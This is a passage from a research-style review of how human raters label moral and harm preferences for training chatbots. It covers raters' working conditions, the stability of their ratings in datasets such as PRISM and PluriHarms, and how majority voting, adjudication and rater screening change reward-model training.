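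The Guardian had firmer evidence that the rules for moral labels changed. It saw an April 2025 document under which a model could repeat hate speech, harassment or sexually explicit material without a safety violation if the user had supplied the material. Rachael Sawyer, a rater, said some responses that had been unacceptable a year earlier were now "perfectly permissible". Google said its policies on hate speech had not changed.

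If a company combined ratings from before and after the change without recording which rule applied, raters who had only followed different instructions would appear to disagree about harm. Another rater told the Guardian that guidelines changed too quickly for people to apply them consistently.

### Shorter deadlines and unpaid work

Several of Google's raters also described growing time pressure. One had 30 minutes per task at first. Six months later, she had 15 minutes to read, fact-check and rate responses of about 500 words. Another, Rebecca Jackson-Artis, first heard that quality mattered more than speed, but a supervisor later told her to "just get the numbers done". Bloomberg had earlier seen documents with deadlines as short as three minutes, according to a passage quoted by OSNews.

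A survey suggests that more than a few people share such complaints. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by AWU-CWA (a union of workers at Google's parent company) and the advocacy group TechEquity, draws on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States and 15 interviews. Among the workers who had an estimated time for each task, more than half felt that it was often too short to do the task accurately. In the whole sample, 87% said they regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training. The report also lists unclear evaluation metrics among the problems that leave workers with little control over their work.

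In October 2026 the Turkish news site Bianet published an account by "Victoria", a communications expert who had worked for a leading AI lab through a company that supplies raters. Soon after she started, the client sharply cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for tasks that ran over. Raters who need more time than the limit allows then have a financial reason to stop reading or to choose whichever answer is quickest to justify.

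The client also tripled the number of workers on the project, and Victoria's hours fell from 20 a week to a total of three over her last two weeks. The project had a chat channel, as InstructGPT's did, but team leaders rarely answered questions about changes to the guidelines. Workers worried that a single poor rating of their work could get them removed.

Their fear was reasonable, at least on some platforms. Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026) summarises an essay by Julián Posada, a researcher at Yale. Posada found that the terms of Outlier, Scale AI's platform for raters, allow the company to delay pay during an investigation and to close an account immediately for any reason. The essay also cites the journalist Josh Dzieza, who interviewed more than 30 platform workers. Nearly all described rising demands, less time per task and falling pay.

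These accounts show that some raters work under pressure to hurry and to satisfy the client. We can't determine how this pressure changed the raters' labels from the accounts or from the experiments on deadlines, which have conflicting results.

### Who is willing to talk

People with a grievance are probably more likely than contented colleagues to contact a journalist or answer a union's survey. Fortune (2025) reported that a team leader among Google's raters had circulated a union survey about pay and conditions. This may not have been the survey behind the union's report, but colleagues reached this way are unlikely to be a random sample of the country's data workers.

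GlobalLogic's raters were also in a dispute with their employer. Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise* reported that more than 200 had lost their jobs after seeking better conditions. Raters in such a dispute have a motive to describe the work harshly, but those who want to keep their jobs also have a reason to stay silent.

Confidentiality agreements also hide information. Victoria withheld her real name because of clauses in her contract. Most of the workers in *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026), an article on the Chinese news site Ifeng, also used pseudonyms because they feared reprisals. One of them, "Katya", never learned whose model she was training, because managers referred only to "the client". Workers in her position can describe their instructions and deadlines but don't know what happens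 to their labels.

Bianet also heard a less negative account from "Deniz", who had rated for the Russian company Yandex in a team of 30. Deniz trusted the team leaders and had worked there for two years when the project ended without notice.

### Help from friends and family

Raters who can't see one another's answers on the platform can still talk elsewhere. Gray, Ali and colleagues (2016), in *The Crowd is a Collaborative Network*, studied workers on Mechanical Turk, Microsoft's internal platform and two smaller services. They collected 1,364 surveys and interviewed 118 people in India. Workers helped one another open accounts, find well-paid tasks and sometimes complete the tasks.

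To measure how workers found tasks, the researchers paid people on Mechanical Turk 25 cents to mark their location on a map. Of the 4,856 responses, 41.3% came from people who had heard about the task on an online forum, and 36.0% from people who had searched the site. Forum users submitted more than half of the responses at the busiest times. When workers finish a batch of labels within hours of its release, the labels may therefore come largely from members of the same forums, who could share habits and expectations even if they never discuss an answer.

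Help with the answers themselves seems to have been less common. About 5% of workers said they typically asked on a forum or blog when they didn't understand instructions, and another 5% said they asked a friend or relative who did similar work. These figures don't cover every kind of help. A married couple in the study passed tasks to each other according to their skills. Another worker, Kali, had her sons help categorise search terms and "adult content" because they recognised more of the words.

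In such cases, a label recorded under one worker's name is partly another person's judgement. If both people have accounts and label the same item, a developer may count one opinion twice. The researchers suggest separating tasks that allow collaboration from those that need independent answers, and telling workers clearly which is which.

The fieldwork is more than a decade old, and the researchers recruited some interviewees through forums and referrals, which would favour well-connected workers. It shows that a developer can't assume that workers act independently just because the software keeps them apart, but it doesn't measure how often today's preference raters do so.

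### Whose view the rater records

Even a rater who works alone may record what they think the client wants. For *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023), Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues interviewed nine Mechanical Turk workers who shared their screens while labelling tweets for misogynistic hate speech. Most put the client's instructions above their own values, largely because clients could refuse to pay. One, asked to apply definitions she didn't always accept, said, "Do I think it's always hate speech? No, but uh, you follow the rules".

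The same worker, however, said that she sometimes stood by her own values and got into trouble for it. Another, with more than four years' experience, felt his standing on the platform gave him some power to keep his own view. If this is common, established workers may record their opinions more freely than newcomers, who have more to lose from a rejection.

Nine people are too few to show how common any of this is, and they may have stressed their obedience because they were speaking to researchers who commission such work. A related experiment with 109 workers offers some indirect support. Workers who scored higher on a questionnaire about acting in line with their moral principles agreed less with expert labels. Hettiachchi and colleagues suggest that workers had to suppress their own values to match the experts, although a correlation can't establish this.

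In the interviews, one worker said that past tasks had conditioned her to expect "true" hate speech to contain a call to violence, or at least to go beyond political incorrectness. When the next client asks for her opinion without defining hate speech, she may apply a definition she learned from another client's guideline, and a developer would find that influence hard to detect.

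## How stable moral and harm ratings are in existing datasets

Suppose 100 raters answer the grandmother question, and 60 choose Response A (the white lie) while 40 choose Response B. They might all have firm views that they would repeat next week, or they might all be torn, each with a 60% chance of choosing A on any given day. A developer who asks only once can't distinguish these cases. If the developer asked again, none of the firm raters would switch, but about 48 of the torn ones would (100 × 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48).

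Raters who are torn about an item are probably easier to sway with a vote count or a model suggestion. It is hard to tell how common they are, because few datasets record the same person's answer to the same item twice. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for repeated and similar items in two datasets and argued that many ratings don't reflect genuine preferences. People in both datasets did contradict themselves, but less often than the paper's main figures suggest.

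### Similar items in PRISM and PluriHarms

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people from 75 countries chat with 21 language models. Each participant wrote an opening message and rated replies from up to four models on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The highest-rated model then continued the conversation, giving two replies at each turn. The software stored ratings as numbers from 1 to 100 but hid the numbers so they wouldn't anchor later ratings.

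In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of the same 150 chatbot requests from 0 to 100. They used mostly borderline requests to study disagreement.

Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to score how close two texts are in meaning, with identical texts scoring 1. They kept pairs rated by the same person that scored at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms, where no request appeared twice. They called a pair inconsistent if its two ratings were at least 15 points apart.

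| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Similar pairs | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |

In the most striking PRISM case, a participant wrote "Hello" and the model replied, "Hi there! How can I help you today?" The participant rated this same exchange 10, 50 and 100.

### How many of the pairs were true repeats

Of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical replies. In the 71 pairs with different replies, the participant may simply have preferred one reply to the other. Only 44 pairs had the same prompt, the same reply and the same model.

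An appendix reports an inconsistency rate of 54.9% for a larger PRISM pool of 43,933 pairs. Many of these pairs are probably different models' replies to the same message, which participants were supposed to score differently. If 8,011 conversations each opened with four replies, they would produce about 48,000 such pairs.

Even the 44 exact repeats may not have been rated on separate occasions. The PRISM task took 70 minutes on average, and a model could have given the same reply twice on one screen. In one of the 44 cases, a participant thanked the model for its advice and rated the same long reply 100 and 50. People don't usually open a conversation with thanks, so the two copies may well have appeared side by side. A participant who saw them together might have given one a lower score because they thought they had to pick a winner.

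The 673 PluriHarms comparisons come from only seven pairs of requests. One researcher judged three pairs equivalent. In the other four, the researcher expected people to rate one request as more harmful, such as the more graphic of two requests for a story about children tormenting a cat. In about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" comparisons, the rater did rate the expected request as more harmful. That leaves at most 134 contradictions, or a fifth of all comparisons.

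The three equivalent pairs provide better evidence. In 16.7% of these comparisons, a rater's two scores were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 and 0 to two differently worded requests for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls. But these requests averaged 79.6 and 64.7, so raters may have seen a real difference between them. Two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives both averaged 6.2.

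### Four explanations for a changed rating

Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 exact repeats into four categories:

| Category | Cases | Example | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the rater has no preference but answers anyway | 25 | The "Hello" exchange, rated 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude or give less weight |
| Constructed preference: the rater forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, rated 87 and 54 | Improve the question |
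| Measurement artefact: the rater misreads the item or the task | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's message, rated 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen raters |
| Genuine preference: the rater has a real view, though it may be unsettled | 1 | A reply agreeing that no good person leads an insurrection, rated 63 and 85 | Use for training |

Converse introduced the idea of a non-attitude in a 1964 study, after finding that many people gave almost random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Constructed preferences carry some information because they show which considerations a person finds relevant. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who chooses A three times out of four has a weak preference that a model can reasonably learn.

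The researchers could not observe why a rating had changed, so they inferred the category mostly from the content. They called a case a non-attitude if they could not think of a plausible preference behind it. All 18 cases of greetings and other small talk fell into this category, but that largely follows from the definition.

Only four of the 44 cases involved ethical or political values. The researchers classified three of these as constructed preferences and one as genuine. Four cases are too few to estimate how often moral ratings lack a real preference. The researchers also selected all 44 cases for inconsistency, which excluded stable genuine preferences from the sample.

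### Removing inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing inconsistent raters flipped the majority harm label for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. For this analysis they used a different measure of inconsistency. They grouped the prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated for each rater and theme

$$\text{inconsistency ratio}=\frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within the theme}}{\text{average variance of random sets of that rater's scores}}$$

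where each random set contains as many scores as the theme. A ratio near 1 means that a rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. Most raters averaged below 1, so their scores were not random.

The researchers then simulated teams by repeatedly drawing five raters and taking the majority label, with a score of 50 as the threshold for "harmful". Compared with teams drawn from everyone, teams from the more consistent half of raters gave a different label for 17 of the 150 prompts, and teams from the less consistent half did so for 11. The 18.6% seems to be the sum of the two (28 of 150). Removing the less consistent half changed only 11.3% of labels. Some of those changes may be due to chance, since the simulation had no random half of raters for comparison.

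The measure can also penalise careful raters, because PluriHarms deliberately includes both mild and severe requests. Suppose one person rates five privacy requests 90, 95, 95, 100 and 100, and another rates them 40, 60, 80, 95 and 100. The variances are 14 and 500, so the second person will probably have the higher ratio, even if both would repeat their scores exactly the next day. The second person may just see more difference between a nosy question and a plan to stalk someone.

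The less consistent half of raters also gave harm scores 13.2 points lower on average. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this as a bias that inconsistent raters introduce. But if permissive raters score borderline requests lower than others do and still score severe requests high, their scores will spread out more and they will look inconsistent. Filtering them out would then remove a viewpoint and make the labels stricter. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

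A developer couldn't easily screen out these raters in advance either, since demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in the ratio. Some differences between raters seem to persist across items, though. Li and colleagues found that safety models predicted people's harm ratings significantly better when adapted to each individual, which wouldn't happen if the differences were all noise. Part of the gain could come from rating habits, such as using the top of the scale more often.

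### The same moral choice over two weeks

A better test is to ask people the same moral question many times. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people on Prolific which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. In the larger of their two studies, the patients differed in details such as how many years of life they would gain and how long they had waited. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks.

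Six of the pairs came up twice in every session. The software shuffled the patients' positions and the order of the details to make participants less likely to recognise the repeated pairs. The researchers designed three of the six to be easy and three to be controversial.

Participants made their own usual choice at least 99% of the time on the easy pairs and 86% to 88% of the time on the controversial ones. Someone who decided by tossing a coin 20 times would make their "usual" choice about 59% of the time, because one side nearly always comes out ahead by luck. A person who chooses one patient 86% of the time will give different answers on two randomly chosen occasions about 24% of the time. Only 5 of the 52 people analysed gave the same answer every time on all six pairs.

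Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main reason participants' answers varied. The software asked them to confirm each choice, and they changed it less than 2% of the time. They also took longer over answers that differed from their usual choice (13.7 seconds compared with 9.1 on one pair).

Boerstler and colleagues think people waver when a decision is close. They fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each person's choices to estimate how much weight that person gave to each detail, then used the weights to score each patient. Choices on the controversial pairs were less stable when the two patients' scores were close. However, the estimates included the repeated choices, so wavering would have pushed the scores somewhat closer together.

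Instability also affects models of one person's values. The researchers trained a separate model on each session's answers and compared its predictions with those of models from the same person's other sessions. In the larger study, models of the simpler kind agreed with each other on 83% of all possible pairs of patients. Agreement was 89% for a simulated participant who followed fixed rules, so limited data caused much but not all of the disagreement.

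These results suggest that people usually have a preference even on hard moral questions, though often a weak one. This conclusion is milder than Ghafouri and colleagues'. Ordinary raters may be less stable than the participants, because the analysis excluded the 30 of 82 recruits who answered fewer than half of the questions. Raters also have many more things to weigh in a chatbot's reply than in a short list of facts about two patients.

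### How many raters an item needs

Developers could also respond to uncertain ratings by asking more people. Most researchers use one to five raters per item, according to *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026). *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), a study from Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology, tested whether that is enough to compare two AI models reliably. The researchers simulated ratings based on five sets of real ones, including judgements of toxicity, safety and offensiveness. They made one imaginary model answer as the human raters did and a second answer slightly differently, then checked which budgets were enough to detect the difference.

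The best use of a budget depended on what the developer measured. When the researchers compared each model's answers with the majority label, they usually got the best results with one or two raters per item and more items. When they compared the full spread of answers, such as a 60–40 split, they needed no more than 1,000 ratings in total but usually far more than ten raters per item. On the toxicity data, 120 raters per item gave the best result with 1,000 ratings.

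At 120 raters per comment, 1,000 ratings cover only about eight comments. That may be enough to show that two simulated models differ, but eight comments can't represent every kind of harm a developer cares about. Pandita and colleagues also haven't checked their recommendations on newly collected ratings.

The simulation draws each rating independently, so it leaves out correlated errors between raters. It also ignores who gave each rating. A follow-up, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), accounts for rater behaviour and finds that developers need larger budgets. Few datasets were available for that work because public datasets often omit the identifiers that link a person's ratings.

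More raters would give a more precise estimate of the 60–40 split on the grandmother question, but the developer has to ask the same people again to learn whether they were firm or torn.

### Repeated items as a check

Raters whose answers are unstable may be easier to influence, but instability doesn't prove that influence occurred. Participants in PRISM, PluriHarms and the kidney study changed their answers without seeing anyone else's. None of these studies tested whether people with less stable answers are more likely to conform. Stable answers don't prove independence either, since a rater who always guesses what the client wants can be consistent.

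Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between and preferably in a different session. In their example, five raters label 2,000 items each at 50 cents a label, which costs $5,000. Repeating 5% of the items adds $250. They estimate that adding reworded versions of some items would raise the extra cost to between 15% and 25%. A research-grade check, which includes retesting 20% to 30% of items after a week or two, would add at least 50%.

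Repeating 15 to 20 items per rater, the minimum Ghafouri and colleagues recommend, gives only a rough estimate of each rater's consistency. A rater who gives the same answer on 16 of 20 repeated items could have a true rate anywhere from about 58% to 92%. For someone who labels only 200 items, 15 to 20 repeats would be 7.5% to 10% of them.

The kidney study's easy pairs were almost perfectly stable, so a developer who repeats mostly easy items will learn little about the contested ones. It would be better to sample contested items separately and report their stability on its own. If many raters change their answers on the same item, the cause is probably a hard question rather than unreliable raters.

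Repeated items can also provide the baseline that Bocian's conformity experiments lacked. If 20% of raters change their answer when they see the same item again, and 30% of a randomly chosen second group change theirs after also seeing a vote count, the vote count accounts for about 10 of those 30 percentage points.

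## What consensus procedures do to moral labels in preference training

A developer who has five labels for the grandmother pair still has to decide what goes into the training data. That decision affects how strongly the trained model favours one side, and sometimes which side it favours.

### How votes become a reward gap

Suppose a developer has a very large number of preference pairs just like the grandmother pair. Response A recommends the white lie and Response B advises against it. Raters work independently, and each has a 60% chance of choosing A. When the developer fits a Bradley–Terry model to their choices, the best gap between the two scores is the logarithm of the odds:

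$$r_A-r_B=\ln\frac{\text{share of recorded choices for }A}{\text{share of recorded choices for }B}$$

For a 60–40 split, the gap is ln(60/40), or 0.41.

Now suppose the developer puts the raters in groups of five and records only each group's majority. A wins in 68% of the groups and B in 32%, so the gap rises to 0.77. A looks like a clearer favourite, even though no rater has changed their mind.

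A model suggestion can do more damage. Suppose every rater sees a suggestion of B, and half of them adopt it whatever they think. The other half still choose A 60% of the time, so A's share falls to 30% and the reward gap between A and B becomes −0.85. The reward model then favours B, which most raters would have rejected on their own.

The effect on the chatbot also depends on the penalty that keeps it close to its starting point. If $\beta$ is the weight of that penalty and training works perfectly, then

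$$\text{odds of writing }A\text{ after training}=\text{odds before}\times\exp\left(\frac{r_A-r_B}{\beta}\right)$$

Suppose the model is equally likely to write either response before training. With $\beta=1$, it ends up writing A exactly as often as the records favour A. With $\beta=0.1$, it goes much further:

| What the developer records | A's share of the records | Reward gap | A's share of the trained model's answers ($\beta=0.1$) |
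|---|---|---|---|
| Each rater's own choice | 60% | 0.41 | 98% |
| The majority in each group of five | 68% | 0.77 | over 99.9% |
| Each choice, after half adopt the suggestion of B | 30% | −0.85 | under 0.1% |
| The majority in each group of five, after half adopt it | 16% | −1.64 | under 0.1% |

With a weak penalty, a view held by a 40% minority almost vanishes from the model's answers even if the developer keeps every label. Majority voting then makes little difference, but the suggestion changes the advice nearly every user receives.

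These figures assume identical items, enough data for random variation to average out, and a Bradley–Terry model that fits the recorded shares exactly. Real pairs differ and usually have only a few labels each, so a reward model has to estimate from similar pairs how people would split. The 50% adoption rate is only an illustration.

### Majority vote and discarded items

Majority vote discards the outvoted labels on each item, but a view held by a minority of raters can still win some items. In the example, B wins in 32% of groups of five because some groups happen to include three or more of its supporters. In groups of 101, B would win only about 2% of the time. Condorcet's theorem is a reason to use larger groups for factual questions, but on a question of values they only remove more of the minority's labels.

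*When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) argues that when a statement may demean a group, members of that group are usually well placed to judge whether it is harmful. If few raters belong to the group, the others can outvote them every time, even when those few know more.

Raters who lose a vote may have read the item just as carefully as the majority. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) analysed 20,148 social media posts, each labelled by three crowdworkers as hate speech, offensive or normal. The workers disagreed on almost half of the posts in the training set. For 43% of the disputed posts in the test set, they disagreed only over whether the post was hateful or merely offensive.

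The workers also highlighted the words that justified their labels. In 58% of the cases where two workers disagreed about whether a post was hateful or offensive, at least half of the words that either worker highlighted were highlighted by both. These pairs had apparently noticed the same insult but disagreed about whether it was hate speech. This is good evidence against careless reading, although workers who misunderstood the definition of hate speech might also have highlighted the same words.

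*Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* notes that a project may require a unanimous vote instead of a bare majority, and that developers either discard items without a majority or send them to another rater. If the developer in the example kept only unanimous groups of five, 9% of the groups would remain, and A would win 88% of those, for a gap of 2.03. A rule meant to remove doubtful labels would make an evenly contested question look more settled than majority voting would.

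Some real items are more divisive than others, so a unanimity rule mostly removes the contested ones. The model then gets little training on questions like the grandmother's, and its answers to them depend on what it learned from easier questions. *SAFER* (2025) describes a similar problem. The study used a model's internal features to find suspicious preference pairs, and removed between 2% and 10% of a dataset. Removing a few pairs improved the reward model's safety scores, but removing more also threw out rare borderline cases that it needed. The study didn't select pairs by rater disagreement, so the result applies only indirectly to disputed items.

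### Discussion, adjudication and screening

Discussion gives a minority the chance to persuade the others. In *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (2024), annotators first labelled each sample alone, then individually reviewed the majority's answers and flagged those they disagreed with. Whoever had flagged a sample explained why to a group of speakers of the same language, and the group tried to agree. If it couldn't, the sample got the label "No consensus". One dissenter could therefore reopen a label that majority voting would have settled, and didn't have to give in.

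Other procedures, such as the consensus meetings of Google's raters, may not preserve the minority's answers. If every discussion ended with the answer most raters gave at first, the labels would favour A by 68 to 32, just as under majority voting. But all five raters would have recorded the same answer, so a developer who kept only the final labels could not tell that anyone had disagreed.

Discussion can also affect items that the group never sees. In *Judgment Sieve* (2023), researchers put crowdworkers in groups of two or three to discuss items they had disagreed on. Someone had to propose a guideline for future annotators before anyone could leave, and the researchers added five of these guidelines to the instructions for labelling toxicity. Later annotators could therefore be told to apply an exception that a dissenter had argued for, or the opposite rule if the dissenter had lost the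 argument.

In expert adjudication, the result depends on who adjudicates. In the example, 91% of the groups of five are not unanimous. If one adjudicator decided all of these and always preferred B, B would win 92% of the final labels, even though 60% of raters favour A.

An adjudicator may also lack the relevant experience. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Kapania and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data annotation, describes a study of tweets from vulnerable communities in Chicago. People from those communities marked more of the tweets as aggressive than student annotators did. If a student had settled the disagreements, the dataset would have lost many of the community members' "aggressive" labels.

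Screening raters by how often they agree with each other removes people rather than individual labels. Suppose 60 of 100 raters always prefer answers like A, and the other 40 always prefer answers like B. Each of the 60 agrees with 60% of the other raters, while each of the 40 agrees with only 39%. A developer who drops everyone below 50% drops all 40. If contested questions make up only a fifth of the work and everyone agrees on the rest, the figures become 92% and 88%. A 50% cut-off would then drop nobody, but a 90% cut-off would still drop all 40.

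Once those raters have gone, every later item lacks their labels, and agreement among the remaining raters looks excellent. When OpenAI screened raters for InstructGPT, it instead compared candidates with its own researchers. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) notes that this comparison was one of four criteria, so we can't tell from it how many candidates OpenAI rejected for their moral views.

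### Three models of what raters are for

Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that judging these procedures requires knowing why the developer asked for the labels. The paper sets out three possible roles for raters.

- Under the extension model, raters apply the developer's own judgement to more cases than the developer has time for. A rater who departs from the developer's view has made a mistake.
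- Under the evidence model, raters supply information that the developer lacks. This may be information about a fact, such as a safe dose of medicine, or about what a community believes.
- Under the authority model, raters have a right to decide how the system behaves because they represent the public. They act as a small legislature, and the developer accepts their decision even without thinking it correct.

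The first two models resemble Röttger's prescriptive and descriptive labelling. The authority model adds the question of who is entitled to decide. A survey might show that 60% of people favour the white lie, but that alone would not oblige a developer to build a chatbot that recommends it.

Coyne discusses majority voting and screening directly. The other three rows of this table apply the same reasoning to the remaining procedures.

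| Procedure | Extension | Evidence about a fact | Evidence about public opinion | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Proper | Proper if raters are independent and usually right | Damaging, because it hides the split | May be fair if the raters represent the public |
| Discussion to agreement | Proper if it clarifies the developer's rule | Useful if people exchange reasons | Damaging, unless the aim is to learn what people think after debate | May be fair if everyone has an equal say |
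| Expert adjudication | Proper if the expert knows the rule | Proper if the expert knows more | Damaging | Damaging, because it overrules the representatives |
| Screening by agreement | Proper if the comparison is with the developer | Useful for finding careless raters | Damaging | Damaging |
| Discarding disputed items | Risky, because these items show where the rule is unclear | Acceptable if enough hard items remain | Damaging | Damaging, because it removes the decisions that most need a vote |

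Whether a screening test improves a dataset therefore depends on what the developer wants the labels to measure. If the developer has banned advice that involves deception, dropping raters who keep choosing A makes the labels more accurate. But if the developer wants to know what people think about lying to someone with dementia, dropping those raters distorts the result.

Coyne classes InstructGPT under the extension model, since OpenAI's researchers said they were aligning it to their own preferences. Anthropic's early work fits the evidence model better, because it let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and didn't filter raters by agreement. But Anthropic also discussed hard cases with raters in a shared channel, which Coyne thinks made the raters' judgement less independent.

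Mixing the models can mislead the public as well as spoil the labels. A company might select raters who agree with its staff, then say that its chatbot reflects what ordinary people consider harmful. The public would then appear partly responsible for the chatbot's behaviour, although the company had in effect made the decisions itself. Coyne also suggests that this kind of confusion sometimes causes developers to lose minority preferences, when they want to measure public opinion but treat outliers as noise.

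Coyne recommends a separate pipeline for each quality a developer wants. A company may decide its chatbot's tone, but should ask the community what counts as offensive and get binding public input on political controversies. If reasonable people keep disagreeing and no independent standard settles the matter, Coyne would allow the extension or authority model but not the evidence model.

The grandmother question seems to belong in that last group. Someone who thinks it has a right answer could object that raters' judgements are evidence about that answer, so the choice of model depends on a dispute in moral philosophy. The authority model is also hard to apply in practice, because it requires a company willing to be overruled by its raters and a group of raters more representative than a few dozen contractors.

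### The case for consensus

Some labels are wrong, and keeping them does not protect anyone's values. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) gives an example from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset of preference pairs about safety. A user asks how to hide a licence plate so they can take petrol without paying. The response labelled safer suggests a better way to hide it, while the one labelled less safe doesn't help. A second opinion would probably have caught this. But agreement wouldn't fix the dataset's larger problem, because its labels only record which response is safer, and both may be dangerous.

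Liu and colleagues tested whether they could correct such labels automatically in the Skywork project. Their filter kept each recorded preference that matched the scores of two reward models and reversed each one that didn't. People who checked the results agreed with 86% of the preferences it kept and 92% of its reversals. With a single older reward model as the filter, people agreed with only 69% and 57%. So a good filter can find real mistakes, although the project had favoured objective and uncontroversial pairs.

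Selecting for agreement can also produce a better model. Yao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Less Data, Better Alignment*, had three AI evaluators score 54,236 responses for helpfulness, factual accuracy and conciseness. They kept the 1,871 responses (3.45%) that all three rated clearly good or clearly bad, with similar scores. A language model trained on these responses scored 7.50 out of 10 on a test of general conversation. Training on an equally large set selected without the check for similar scores gave 7.20, and training on a random selection gave 7.10.

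This supports filtering for general quality but provides little evidence about moral minorities. The evaluators were copies of one model with different instructions, so their agreement meant that a response was good or bad in three respects, not that people with different values accepted it. The trained model also got worse at mathematics, perhaps because the conciseness evaluator had penalised long derivations.

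Consensus has a further advantage when a developer needs to apply one rule evenly. If 60% of raters consider a certain insult hateful, two separate groups of five will reach opposite majorities about 43% of the time. Two people who post the same insult could then be treated differently depending on who labeled their posts. A clear rule would prevent this, as would an adjudicator who decides similar cases alike.

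A rater's first answer doesn't always best represent their values. Someone may favour Response B until a colleague explains how distressing it can be for a person with dementia to learn of a death again and again. The changed answer is better informed, and a developer may reasonably prefer it. As with Ho and Yin's dog photographs, discussion may help when a moral disagreement comes from a factual mistake.

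*Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) defends majority voting on the condition that raters are reasonably reliable. Condorcet's theorem has a similar condition, and nobody can check whether raters meet either one on a moral question.

### Disputed pairs in preference data

The argument for removing errors would be stronger if most disagreements came from errors. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied the causes of disagreement in two datasets of preference pairs, MultiPref, which had four raters per pair, and HelpSteer2, which had three to five. The researchers counted a pair as disputed if raters favoured different responses, unless all of them had only slight preferences or called it a tie. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were disputed.

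The researchers then read samples of the disputed pairs. Errors in a response contributed to 14% of the disputes in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Different preferences about length contributed to 38% and 44%, and some disputes had several causes. Assigning these categories required judgement, and the researchers who did it agreed only moderately (kappa of 0.58 to 0.59).

Some of the disputes were about morality, though many were not. In one, a user asked for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One response said there were none, while the other listed some. In 20% of the disputes in MultiPref, both responses refused the request but did so differently, for example by lecturing the user or by politely declining.

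Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on each dataset to find out how they scored such pairs. One kind learned from the helpfulness scores, from 1 to 5, that HelpSteer2's raters had given each response. When the researchers combined the raters' labels before training, the model's scores for the two responses differed by these amounts on average:

| Pairs in HelpSteer2 | Difference in reward |
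|---|---|
| Raters agreed on the better response | 1.57 |
| Most raters called it a tie | 0.86 |
| Raters favoured different responses | 1.22 |
| Raters strongly favoured different responses | 1.34 |

The model favored one response more strongly in strongly disputed pairs than in disputed pairs overall, and it scored the strongly disputed pairs more like agreed pairs than like ties. A chatbot trained with these scores would learn to take a firm side on questions that had divided the raters.

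Training on every label instead of the combined ones did not make the reward models' scores any better at separating disputed pairs from agreed ones. The researchers measured this separation on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Standard Bradley–Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49 with either set of labels. Keeping every label produced a smaller gap in the worked example because the model had unlimited data on identical items. Zhang's models instead had to predict disagreement from the text of each new pair, which they failed to do.

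Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead object in *Hidden Consensus* that choosing a single winner hides other acceptable answers. They asked 20 Malaysians to judge three responses to each of 107 prompts. Three people judged the responses to each prompt, and they could accept as many as they liked. For a prompt about the year of Malaysia's independence, for example, someone might accept both 1957, when Malaya became independent, and 1963, when it joined with other territories to form Malaysia. On 79% of the prompts, a majority accepted at least two responses.

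That figure is weaker evidence of cultural differences than it seems. Participants accepted 65% of all the responses they saw. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of the prompts would still have had two or more responses with majority support. The experiment does show that people often find several answers acceptable. A forced choice between two responses can't record that a rater finds both acceptable.

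Munir and colleagues object that when clients refuse to pay for unusual answers, workers agree out of obedience rather than shared understanding. The interviews with Mechanical Turk workers are consistent with this.

### Ways to keep the full spread of labels

*A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection* (2024) sorts methods that preserve disagreement by what they model: individual raters, groups of raters, or the overall distribution of labels. It also warns that some disagreement does not reflect a real difference in perception, so these methods preserve some mistakes too.

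A reward model can represent disagreement if it predicts a range of scores for each response instead of a single number. Suppose all raters give both grandmother responses 3 out of 5. Suppose instead that half give A a 5 and B a 1, while the other half do the reverse. Both responses average 3 in either case, so a single score can't distinguish indifference from strong disagreement. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to predict an average $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. In this example, $\sigma$ would be 0 in the first case and 2 in the second.

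On MultiPref, this model scored 0.62 at separating disputed pairs from agreed ones, while the standard models were no better than guessing. It matched them at predicting which response a rater would prefer (66%). On HelpSteer2 it scored 0.58, and another model that predicted the share of raters giving each score from 1 to 5 reached 0.65. These are real improvements, but the models still make many mistakes. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers could use the predictions to handle divisive prompts separately during training, but they didn't train a chatbot this way.

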